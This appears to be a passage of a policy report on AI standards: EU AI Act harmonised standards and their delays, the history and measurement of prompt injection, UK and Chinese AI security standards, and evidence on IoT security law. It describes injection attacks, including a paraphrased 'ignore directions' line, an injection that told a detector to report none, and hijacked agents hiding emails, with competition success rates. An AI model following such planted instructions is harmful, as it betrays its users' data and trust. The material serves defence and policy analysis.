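| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry due to close on 30 July 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry due to close on 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry due to close on 20 August 2026 |
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | Enquiry due to close on 16 July 2026 |
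| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Enquiry over; JTC 21 was working through comments before a new vote |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July 2026; enquiry expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July 2026; enquiry expected in September |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Under development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development |

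JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to how these documents fit together. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the guide as purely informative. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, which have a code of practice instead.

EN 18286 took about 50 weeks to go from enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard, whose enquiry began in May 2026, would be cited in the spring of 2027. The standards on bias and data would follow around the end of that summer, if their enquiries started on time. These dates are rough, because the Commission may question a technical standard more than a management one.

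### The EU moves the dates

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. By late 2025 it was clear that companies would not have the standards by then, and on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay. The proposal became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, better known as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

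The duties for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. In the law's recitals (its explanatory opening paragraphs), the European Union blames the late arrival of standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Cooley, a law firm, treats the missing standards as the main reason for the delay for stand-alone systems.

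The Commission originally proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with the two dates as an outer limit. Parliament and the Council fixed the dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready. Under the recitals, the Commission is to have the supporting documents in place "in due time", which is a much weaker safeguard than a start date that depends on their availability.

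Systems already on sale get more relief. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without the tests required of a competing system launched in January 2028. The recital does not make clear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a change of design. If it does, a system that retrains every three months could lose its exemption within three months of the relevant date.

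The same amendment gives the standards bodies more work. A new paragraph in Article 40 requires the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the older product laws together.

### Why did the work take so long?

The presentation published by the Council of the EU attributes the delay to the standards being technically complex and the first of their kind. That explanation is more convincing for some of the standards than for others. Quality management is an old field, so it is unsurprising that EN 18286, the standard covering it, was finished first. Its draft has tables matching its clauses to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and to ISO/IEC 42001. Nothing comparable exists for a test of resistance to poisoning, where researchers still break one another's defences.

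JTC 21 also couldn't simply adopt existing international standards. The European Commission prefers to build on these where it can, but judged that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that the Act requires. JTC 21 also started work on the request while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, and lawmakers meanwhile added types of attack and required actions to the security article.

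Wide participation probably delayed the standards further, because more participants usually mean more comments to resolve. CEN-CENELEC describes JTC 21 as having the broadest involvement ever in European AI standardisation, with industry, small firms, academics and civil society represented. This breadth also makes the standards harder to dismiss as the work of a few companies.

The AI standards are late in large part because the original deadline was too short. It gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months, while the Commission puts the average time to develop a European standard at six years. EN 18286 took about 41 months from request to citation, which is quick by comparison. The mistake was to set a fixed date for the law's duties to start and assume that the standards would be developed three times as fast as usual.

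### Should the standards bodies skip the vote?

The argument for skipping steps is that, without a standard, every provider has to guess what "appropriate" security means, and authorities in different countries may judge the same system differently. Large companies can pay lawyers and consultants to help them guess well, but a small one may overspend or stay out of the market. On this view, it is better to publish an imperfect standard now and improve it in a later edition than to publish a polished one after the duties begin. CEN-CENELEC adds that the working groups still see each draft, that the enquiry is still open to everyone, and that the measure is exceptional and temporary.

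Skipping the formal vote removes the national bodies' last chance to reject a text after seeing how the committee has dealt with their comments. Suppose a reviewer notices during the enquiry that a test in the cybersecurity standard assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the training data. If CEN and CENELEC publish without a vote, that assumption stays in the first edition. Once the Commission cites the standard, companies that pass the weak test get the presumption of conformity, and attackers can exploit the known gap until the next edition. The small drafting group draws on experts who were already active, and they tend to be people whose employers can pay for their time. A union or consumer group that sends one person to occasional meetings may therefore see the text only when most of it is settled.

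Urgency was a stronger argument in October 2025, when the duties were ten months away, than it is now. The first deadline for prEN 18282 is now December 2027, which leaves time to deal with serious comments and hold a vote. EN 18286 went through a vote and was still cited within a year of the enquiry. If the Commission finds a flaw later, it can refuse to cite the standard, but then companies would have to wait anyway.

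### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write the technical requirements itself, as "common specifications", when two conditions are met. First, the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, or produced something that departs from the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal contains no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission does not expect to publish one within a reasonable time.

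A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. But a provider that chooses not to follow the specification has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, which makes a common specification less voluntary than a standard. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping parts of the specification.

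With several standards past their deadline, the Commission could argue that it already meets the first condition. The second is harder to show, since prEN 18282 is due for publication in January 2027. Writing common specifications would also require mostly the same engineers who are busy in JTC 21, and companies might build their systems around a specification that is withdrawn a year later. The recitals to the 2026 amendment list common specifications among the documents that were late. Common specifications make most sense for subjects on which the committee is stuck, which could include transparency or human oversight if those drafts are delayed again.

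On 7 October 2026 the Commission proposed to reform the whole system. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the new regulation would set clearer deadlines, state when the Commission may use common specifications, and allow greater use of technical specifications from outside the European bodies. It would also require dedicated repositories where anyone could read standards developed under EU law for free, which follows from the court's rulings on access. The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

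Even a four-year process would have been too slow for the AI Act, because four years from the request of May 2023 is May 2027, nine months after the high-risk duties were originally due to start. A less prominent part of the proposal would let standards bodies issue interim documents, which companies could use to support a claim of conformity while the full standard was still in progress. This part might matter more for security, where attacks change faster than committees can vote. Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to any of the proposal.

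## How did prompt injection get from practitioners to standards bodies?

Researchers published papers on data poisoning and adversarial examples for years before a law named either. Prompt injection became widely known within days, in September 2022, through tweets and blog posts by people building software on GPT-3. The US government published measurements of the problem in January 2025 and a year later asked the public how to secure AI agents.

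### A translation that went wrong

The data scientist Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a line of English into French. The line was an instruction to ignore the model's directions and give "Haha pwned!!" as the translation, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, which it must not follow, but GPT-3 followed them anyway.

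The next day, 12 September, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), comparing it to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, a visitor can delete a table by typing part of a command instead of a username. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data. Willison hoped that model makers could offer something similar, but one version of GPT-3 already took instructions and input separately, and attacks placed in the input still worked. By April 2023 he thought such a fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of language models.

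The first public victim was a recruitment startup, which on 15 September released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Users quickly got the bot to threaten the president. The AI Incident Database files Willison's post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), under this incident. The attack caused only embarrassment, but it required no skill beyond writing a sentence.

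A day later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison argued that a defence that worked 99% of the time would not be enough, because someone would eventually find an attack that got through. He also worried that each new model version might open new holes and force developers to rebuild their defences from scratch.

Practitioners named prompt injection and made it famous, but academic researchers had noticed it too. Willison's first post about it links to an academic paper on the same weakness that had only just come out.

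### Instructions from a stranger

In these early attacks, the person typing to the model was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed that an attacker could also plant instructions in content the model read while handling someone else's request, which they called indirect prompt injection (*Not what you've signed up for*, 2023). They found that when Bing Chat read a web page from the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions on the page could take effect even if the user couldn't see them. They also described attacks through emails and imported code, and a worm that would make an email assistant forward the injection to other people.

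The experiments covered Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. They showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would succeed. Greshake and colleagues also pointed out that prompt injection requires less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine learning and almost no knowledge of the model.

Prompt injection is possible because models receive instructions and other content in one stream of text. Developers can put markers around a web page and train the model to give less weight to commands inside them. This makes the model less likely to follow those commands, but nothing in its design prevents it from doing so.

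A model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because someone who asks an agent to set up a printer from the manual wants it to follow the manual. A second model that checks for attacks has the same weakness as the first. In an example that Willison reproduces, the malicious text also included an instruction for the "injection detector" to report that no injection had taken place, and the detector did so.

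### A list, a catalogue and a number

Three institutions that security staff already used took up prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its list of the top ten risks to web applications, published a similar list for language-model applications in August 2023. Prompt injection ranked first in that edition and the next. A list like this reaches developers who don't read research papers, and gives them some recommended defences. Customers can also use contracts to require suppliers to test for all ten risks. The ranking relies heavily on specialists' judgement, so first place doesn't mean that prompt injection is the most frequently recorded attack.

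MITRE, the non-profit that contributed much of NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS gives prompt injection a code, with separate entries for the direct and indirect forms, and places it among the other steps of an attack, which helps a security team work out what might come next. For example, if an email containing an injected prompt has reached an agent with access to files, the team would look for files leaving the network.

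Flaws in particular products get a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which MITRE also runs. One of the first for prompt injection, in April 2023, was CVE-2023-29374 for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. A LangChain component for solving maths problems ran code the model wrote, so an attacker who could influence the model could run their own code. In June 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot received CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw that could let an attacker extract a company's data by sending a single email, without anyone clicking on it.

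Whereas a paper describes a kind of attack, a CVE number identifies a faulty product, so its maker knows what to fix and its customers know what to check for. CVE numbers only partly suit prompt injection. A LangChain developer could stop the component from running code written by the model, but the model would still be as easy to hijack, and so would other products built on it.

### How often do the attacks work?

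In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published an account of tests of agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and the account, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, now appears under CAISI's name.

The testers used AgentDojo, a free test system from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent received a legitimate task and came across data containing an attack, which succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models at resisting such attacks.

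The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff then worked with red-teamers from the UK government's AI Security Institute to write attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, so an attack couldn't score well merely by fitting the tasks it was written for. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team had not used to develop them.

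The testers also tried five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attack had had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough, so some combinations of task and attack must have failed repeatedly while others eventually succeeded.

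Models have changed a great deal since then, so these percentages don't describe current ones. But testing with only published attacks can still make an agent look safer than it is. An auditor who did that here would have seen 11% and thought the agent fairly safe.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, then ran a much larger test, a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the competition. Each competitor controlled one passage in something the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. The passage had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any hint of it out of the agent's final reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message tells the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline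 as read and leave it out of its summary.

The 464 competitors made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once. How vulnerable a model looks depends heavily on what one counts, as the most and least resistant models show:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
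| Success rate of 2,679 attacks that had already beaten some model | 2.5% | 45% |

The first row includes every failed draft, so it understates how well a finished attack works. But competitors could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker would seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn, and did not study attackers who adapt to the agent's replies.

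Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who sent a thousand emails could expect about five successes. These figures supported Willison's objection to 99% protection.

Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time, but attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, never worked on Opus. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. This suggests a weakness in how models in general learn to follow instructions. Buyers can't assume that the most capable model is the safest, because scores on a hard science test were only weakly related to resistance, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

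The sponsors included companies whose models were in the competition, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper, but the organisers hid the models' names from contestants. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the centre helped design the analysis and will use the data to improve its own tests. The competition has become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a separate bug bounty in which people attack agents in the software that companies deploy.

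### What the government asked, and what it heard

On 8 January 2026, CAISI asked for public comment through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The notice cites the hijacking tests as evidence of the risk, so the link from research to official action is documented here, unlike any link between research and the AI Act's list of attacks.

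The request covered agents that can change something outside themselves, such as a file or a bank balance. It left out ordinary chatbots, and people who use agents to carry out cyberattacks. Besides indirect prompt injection, it asked about poisoned data, models with hidden backdoors, and models that do damage without any attacker. The questions fell into five groups:

- which threats are unique to agents, and how they are changing
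- which defences exist, and how mature they are in research and in practice
- how to assess the security of a particular agent
- how to limit and monitor the places where an agent acts, and whether anyone can undo its actions
- what research, tools and government help would be most useful

NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* promised that the answers would inform voluntary guidelines.

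Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) report in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute summary, that more than 80 substantive comments had arrived by March. The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of creating a new one. Respondents broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection was the leading threat and that training the model to resist it was not enough. Several, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, wanted at least one layer of enforcement outside the model, in ordinary software that applies a fixed rule every time. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for an AI counterpart to the CVE database.

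NIST's own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), is milder. It reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back adoption, and that established cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting. This agreement is weaker evidence than a test, since many respondents sell the remedies they recommend. Okta, for example, sells identity management and asked for agents to have "first-class digital identities".

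NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February without waiting for the comments, as FDD's *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) reports. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative aims to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, foster open-source protocols for agents, and advance research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told clients that none of this was binding, but that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement and what supervisors expect of banks.

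Much of NIST's work on agents since then has dealt with identity. A concept paper that month explored how an organisation could authenticate agents and define their permissions. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for strong identity systems, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. Identity systems can record which agent acted and what it was allowed to do, but they can't show whether its instructions came from its owner or from a stranger's email, because a hijacked agent still has valid credentials.

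NIST's November draft taxonomy indexes attacks on agents separately. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers agents that misbehave without instructions from an attacker, so its definition of an incident excludes a successful prompt injection.

### Limit the agent, or wait for better defences?

Nobody knows how to prevent all prompt injection, so a standard can't sensibly require a company to do it. It could require the company to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires.

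Suppose a company gives its staff an agent that books travel. It reads their email and could, in principle, send messages to anyone and pay by company card. An attacker sends a fake hotel confirmation with a hidden instruction to forward the last 50 emails to an outside address. The agent may forward them if the only defence is the model's training. Ordinary software that lets the agent write only to approved travel suppliers would block the message, however persuasive the instruction, and could also hold every payment until an employee approves it.

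An auditor can check these limits without settling any scientific question. They can read the list of permissions, tell the agent to send a message to a forbidden address and see whether the message is sent. The limits also still apply when the model is replaced, while a defence based on training may not.

Developers can also separate reading untrusted text from taking actions. In April 2023 Willison proposed two models, one that reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and another that has the tools but never sees the text. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes the work agents can automate as repetitive, well-defined and low-risk.

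But limits don't stop every harmful action. The organisers of the competition chose harmful actions close to the agent's real task. An agent that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, and the attacker hid the contract deadline using only that permission. Tighter limits also make an agent less useful, and employees who have to approve 40 actions a day may stop reading the requests. To deal with harm done through permitted actions, a company needs logs and a way to undo what the agent did.

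One argument for waiting is that defences have not lasted well. The comments to NIST include reports of attacks that adapt to a defence and then get past it more than 90% of the time. A standard that named one of those defences could go out of date quickly, as defences against adversarial examples did. Respondents also told NIST that standards for logging and monitoring agents were underdeveloped.

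Wallsten and Oh Lam add an economic objection, that if NIST picks one design for agent identity, every firm has to build to it and the firm whose design won gains a lasting advantage. They expect courts, insurers and government buyers to treat even a voluntary standard as the benchmark. The App Association, which represents small developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company.

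These objections are strong against a standard that prescribes a detection method or an identity system, but much weaker against one that limits permissions. Least privilege is decades old, and no vendor owns it. Waiting is also risky, because companies are already connecting agents to email and payment systems. I would write the permission rules now and leave the choice of detection method open.

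Such a standard could require a company to list everything its agent can read and do, enforce those limits in software outside the model, and have a person approve any irreversible payment or deletion. It could also require new tests, using attacks written for that system, whenever the model changes. Small developers could meet most of these requirements with access controls they already have, although specialist testers would cost them more.

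I would not include a pass mark for resistance to prompt injection in a standard. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to resist 0.5% of attempts and 2.5% of proven attacks, and it failed in 35% of scenarios. A 1% limit would therefore mean little until a standards body decided which of these rates to use and how much effort testers must put into their attacks.

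## How do governments turn their own guidance into binding rules?

The American government has so far published test results, questions and voluntary guidance on prompt injection. Officials in Britain and China have written requirements and then taken them to a standards body. Britain has made such requirements law once, for internet-connected household devices. A voluntary code from 2018 became a European standard in 2020, and three of its guidelines became legal duties in 2024. Britain's code on AI security has also become a standard, but not a law. In China, a 2024 technical document on generative AI became a national standard in 2025, and it supports the system for registering companies' services.

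### Thirteen guidelines and three duties

In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code for makers of connected products such as cameras, baby monitors and smart speakers. The first three of its 13 guidelines were to stop using default passwords, publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and keep software updated. In a vulnerability disclosure policy, the maker states whom to contact about a security flaw and what will happen next. Without one, a researcher may have nobody to tell about a flaw that criminals can use.

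ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Meanwhile the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, was campaigning for a law. Its main evidence was a survey of 330 device makers, 86.7% of which gave outsiders no way to report a flaw, according to IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020). Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its duties took effect on 29 April 2024. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) reports that Britain was the first country to require makers of consumer devices to have a vulnerability disclosure policy.

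The law covers only the first three guidelines, and it weakened the third. A maker only has to state how long it will provide security updates, and no minimum period applies. An official can check much of this from outside by reading a website or trying a password. A maker that follows the matching clauses of EN 303 645 counts as compliant, so the standard has legal effect, although most of it remains voluntary. Importers and shops also have duties. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

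*The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australia has since adopted rules that match the British ones and apply to products made on or after 4 March 2026.

### The same steps for AI

In May 2024 the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* also proposed starting with a voluntary code and following it with a global standard. The proposal covered attacks on AI systems but not attacks carried out with AI.

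The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 that answered the main question, 80% supported the plan and 11% opposed it. Respondents chose to take part, so the 80% does not measure opinion across the industry. Some opponents saw no need for another standard, while others wanted binding requirements at once. techUK (2024), a trade association, told the government that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. BCS, the professional body for IT, wanted a code with mandatory reporting of breaches.

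UK officials chose the standards body ETSI because it gives industry a key role, doesn't charge for its standards and usually works fast. Only 45% of those who answered a question about the draft code's level of detail thought it had enough, but officials commissioned a separate guide with example actions rather than make the code more prescriptive. The guide's lead author was a co-chair at OWASP, the non-profit that publishes top-ten lists of security risks, according to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*.

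The first three steps went faster for AI than they had for devices:

| Step | Connected devices | AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | TS 103 645, February 2019 | TS 104 223, April 2025 |
| European standard | EN 303 645, June 2020 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
| Act of Parliament | December 2022 | Not in the government's plan of January 2025 |
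| Duties in force | April 2024 | None under that plan |

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) changes little from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). It has the same 13 principles and mostly identical wording, and one definition still mentions "the voluntary Code". The step from specification to European standard added a vote by national standards organisations, which then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

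### What must a company do, and what is only advice?

The 13 principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 include the word "shall", which marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard. The other 23 use only "should", which marks a recommendation.

| Phase and principles | "Shall" | Only "should" | Example of a requirement | Example of a recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
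| Design: staff awareness, secure design, risk management, human responsibility | 18 | 8 | Give the system only the permissions it needs | Build in human oversight |
| Development: assets, infrastructure, suppliers, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 | Test every model before release | Use independent testers |
| Deployment: communication with users | 4 | 1 | Tell users how the operator will use their data | Help users during an incident |
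| Maintenance: updates, monitoring | 3 | 5 | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for signs of attack |
| End of life: disposal | 2 | 0 | Securely delete data when retiring a model | None |

The requirements mostly cover documents and processes, while much of the testing and monitoring is advice. A company could log everything, never read the logs and still conform. It must test a model before release, but repeating the security tests after a major update is only recommended.

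The provision on permissions is stronger. An agent that books travel and can also read all the company's files would breach it, unless the agent needed those files to book travel. The introduction lists indirect prompt injection as a reason for the standard, but no provision mentions that attack by name. It falls under a general requirement to design systems that withstand attacks.

When ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025, no law required anyone to follow it. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, lists "None" under directives and regulations, so following the standard brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. In January 2025 the British government acknowledged calls to make the code mandatory but chose to focus on the standard. It promised binding rules only for the few companies that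 develop the most powerful AI.

Legal duties based on the device code took effect five and a half years after its publication. At that pace, duties based on the AI code would take effect in the summer of 2030. The provision most likely to become law first is the one that requires developers and operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. Parliament has already imposed that duty on device makers, and anyone can check online whether a policy exists.

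### How a recommended standard gains force in China

The Chinese government started with a legal duty and added the detail later. Its 2023 Interim Measures require companies whose generative AI services could sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register. The measures don't specify what a good assessment looks like. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the technical requirements as a supporting document that fills this gap.

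TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, circulated a draft of those requirements in 2023 and published the final document, TC260-003, in February 2024. That May, it circulated a draft national standard based on that document. The government issued the final standard on 25 April 2025 as the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November.

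The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard, which companies may in principle ignore. But according to its introduction, the standard supports registration, testing and evaluation. Officials can therefore check a service against it during registration, which gives a company that wants to launch a strong reason to comply. British companies face no such registration requirement before they release a chatbot.

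Much of the standard concerns content rather than attacks. The Chinese word *anquan* in its title can mean safety or security, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly translates it as "safety" because of this focus on content. An appendix lists 31 types of risk, starting with incitement to subvert state power. Others include discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and, for services such as medical advice, unreliable answers.

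The standard also contains security requirements in the ordinary sense. Providers must regularly inspect models for backdoors, monitor inputs for injection attacks, and separate the computers that train a model from those that run it for users. None of these has a numerical pass mark, and the assessor mainly checks that the procedures and records exist. The numbers apply to content:

| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
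| --- | --- | --- |
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, size not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people and separately by software | 1,000 questions for each check | At least 90% acceptable |
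| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The thresholds of 5% for data sources and 90% for answers are in the main text. The other thresholds are in an appendix labelled "for reference", so they have less formal weight, but an assessor who follows the appendix would fail a service that missed any of them.

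### A worked example: a chatbot about Chinese cities

Suppose a company builds a text chatbot that answers questions about Chinese cities and their history. It wants to train the model on two web forums and samples 2,000 posts from each. In the first, 84 posts (4.2%) contain prohibited material, so the company may collect the rest. In the second, 130 posts (6.5%) do, so the company has to leave that forum out.

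After filtering, the company has 20 million texts. Reviewers read 4,000 of them and accept 3,864, or 96.6%, which is enough to pass. Software then checks 2 million and accepts 1.95 million, or 97.5%. This is just below the threshold for the software check, so the company filters the data again and reaches 98.3%.

Next, reviewers accept 931 of 1,000 answers from the model, and the software accepts 918 of another 1,000, so the model passes both checks. However, it refuses only 276 of the 300 prohibited questions, when the minimum is 285. The company trains it to be more cautious, and it then refuses 291. But it also refuses 24 of the 300 legitimate questions, including one about the history of a temple, when the limit is 15. A third version refuses 287 prohibited questions and 12 legitimate ones, so the service passes.

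The reviewers nevertheless rejected 69 of its answers, about one in 14. Ordinary users would probably see a lower rate, because the test questions concentrate on risky subjects.

### A fixed mark or an "appropriate" measure?

A fixed pass mark is easy to apply. Two assessors who use the same questions and judge answers the same way should reach nearly the same result, and a company knows in advance what score it needs. Pairing the two refusal tests also prevents a model from passing by refusing everything, because it would fail the second test.

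Companies could inflate their scores in other ways, especially if they assemble their own questions. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing answers, but its minimum numbers for the 31 types of risk add up to only 1,130. A company could fill the other 870 places with easy questions. If its model failed 15% of the required questions and none of the easy ones, it would score about 91.5% on the whole bank and pass. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If a company uses the same questions for training and for the final test, a high score may show only that the model has learned those questions.

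A model that falls short of the standard can also pass by chance. If the question bank is large, a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would still pass a check of 1,000 questions about one time in six. A company allowed four attempts, each with a fresh sample, would have a roughly even chance of passing at least once. Officials can prevent most of this by using their own secret questions and limiting the number of attempts.

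A duty to do what is "appropriate", as in the AI Act and much of the British text, adapts better. It can cover attacks not yet invented, and it lets a hospital and a video game company take different precautions. But an auditor can easily check that a risk assessment exists and will struggle to show that it is wrong. Under EN 304 223, operators choose their controls partly by cost and their own tolerance for risk, so a company that declares a high tolerance can justify doing little.

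A fixed pass mark works best for a harm that assessors can count and that doesn't change in response to the test. Illegal text in training data fits this fairly well, but prompt injection doesn't because attackers adapt to each defence. For such attacks, a rule could instead set how many attempts testers make and what they know about the system, and require the company to justify the result.

### Did the device law change what companies do?

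The best evidence on this kind of rule comes from Copper Horse, a security consultancy that has surveyed device makers' websites every year since 2018. David Rogers, who co-wrote the surveys, also helped draft the 2018 British code and so has an interest in its success, but Copper Horse publishes all its data for others to check.

The share of makers with a vulnerability disclosure policy rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 27.1% in 2022. It fell to 24.0% in 2023, when the researchers enlarged their sample from 332 makers to 446, then jumped to 35.6% in 2024, when the British duties started, and reached 40.5% in 2025. The timing of the jump suggests that the law had an effect, but the longer-run pace barely changed, averaging about 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022 and about 4.5 from 2022 to 2025. The added makers may have been less careful on average, and if so, the steady pace hides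 some improvement.

A narrower measure from the same research suggests that the law had some effect. It counts makers that publish both a policy and a timetable for dealing with reports, a test based on the British Act. The number rose from 42 of 446 in 2023 to 97 of 458 in 2024 and 136 of 491 in 2025. Some makers mention the Act on their policy page. The watchmaker Casio, for example, had no contact point for security researchers in 2023 but had a page named after the law a year later.

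Comparing shops in different countries helps to separate the law from the general trend. The researchers list popular device makers that each shop stocks and count those with a policy. The figures below cover the same 11 retailers each year:

| Retailers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom (3) | 23 of 41 (56%) | 31 of 45 (69%) | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| European Union (5) | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
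| United States (3) | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

In the year the duties started, the British share rose by 13 points, compared with five in the EU and seven in the United States. This is consistent with the law having worked, although the samples are small. The following year, the American share rose by 32 points with no comparable law. Part of that increase may come from the researchers' new limit of 15 makers per shop, which cut Walmart's list from 29 to 15. Makers also sell in several countries, so a policy that one of them writes for Britain also counts towards the American share.

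Publicity may have helped too. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* found that 28% of 75 connected-device makers had no easily discoverable security contact. A year later the figure was 13%, according to Consumer Reports' *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025).

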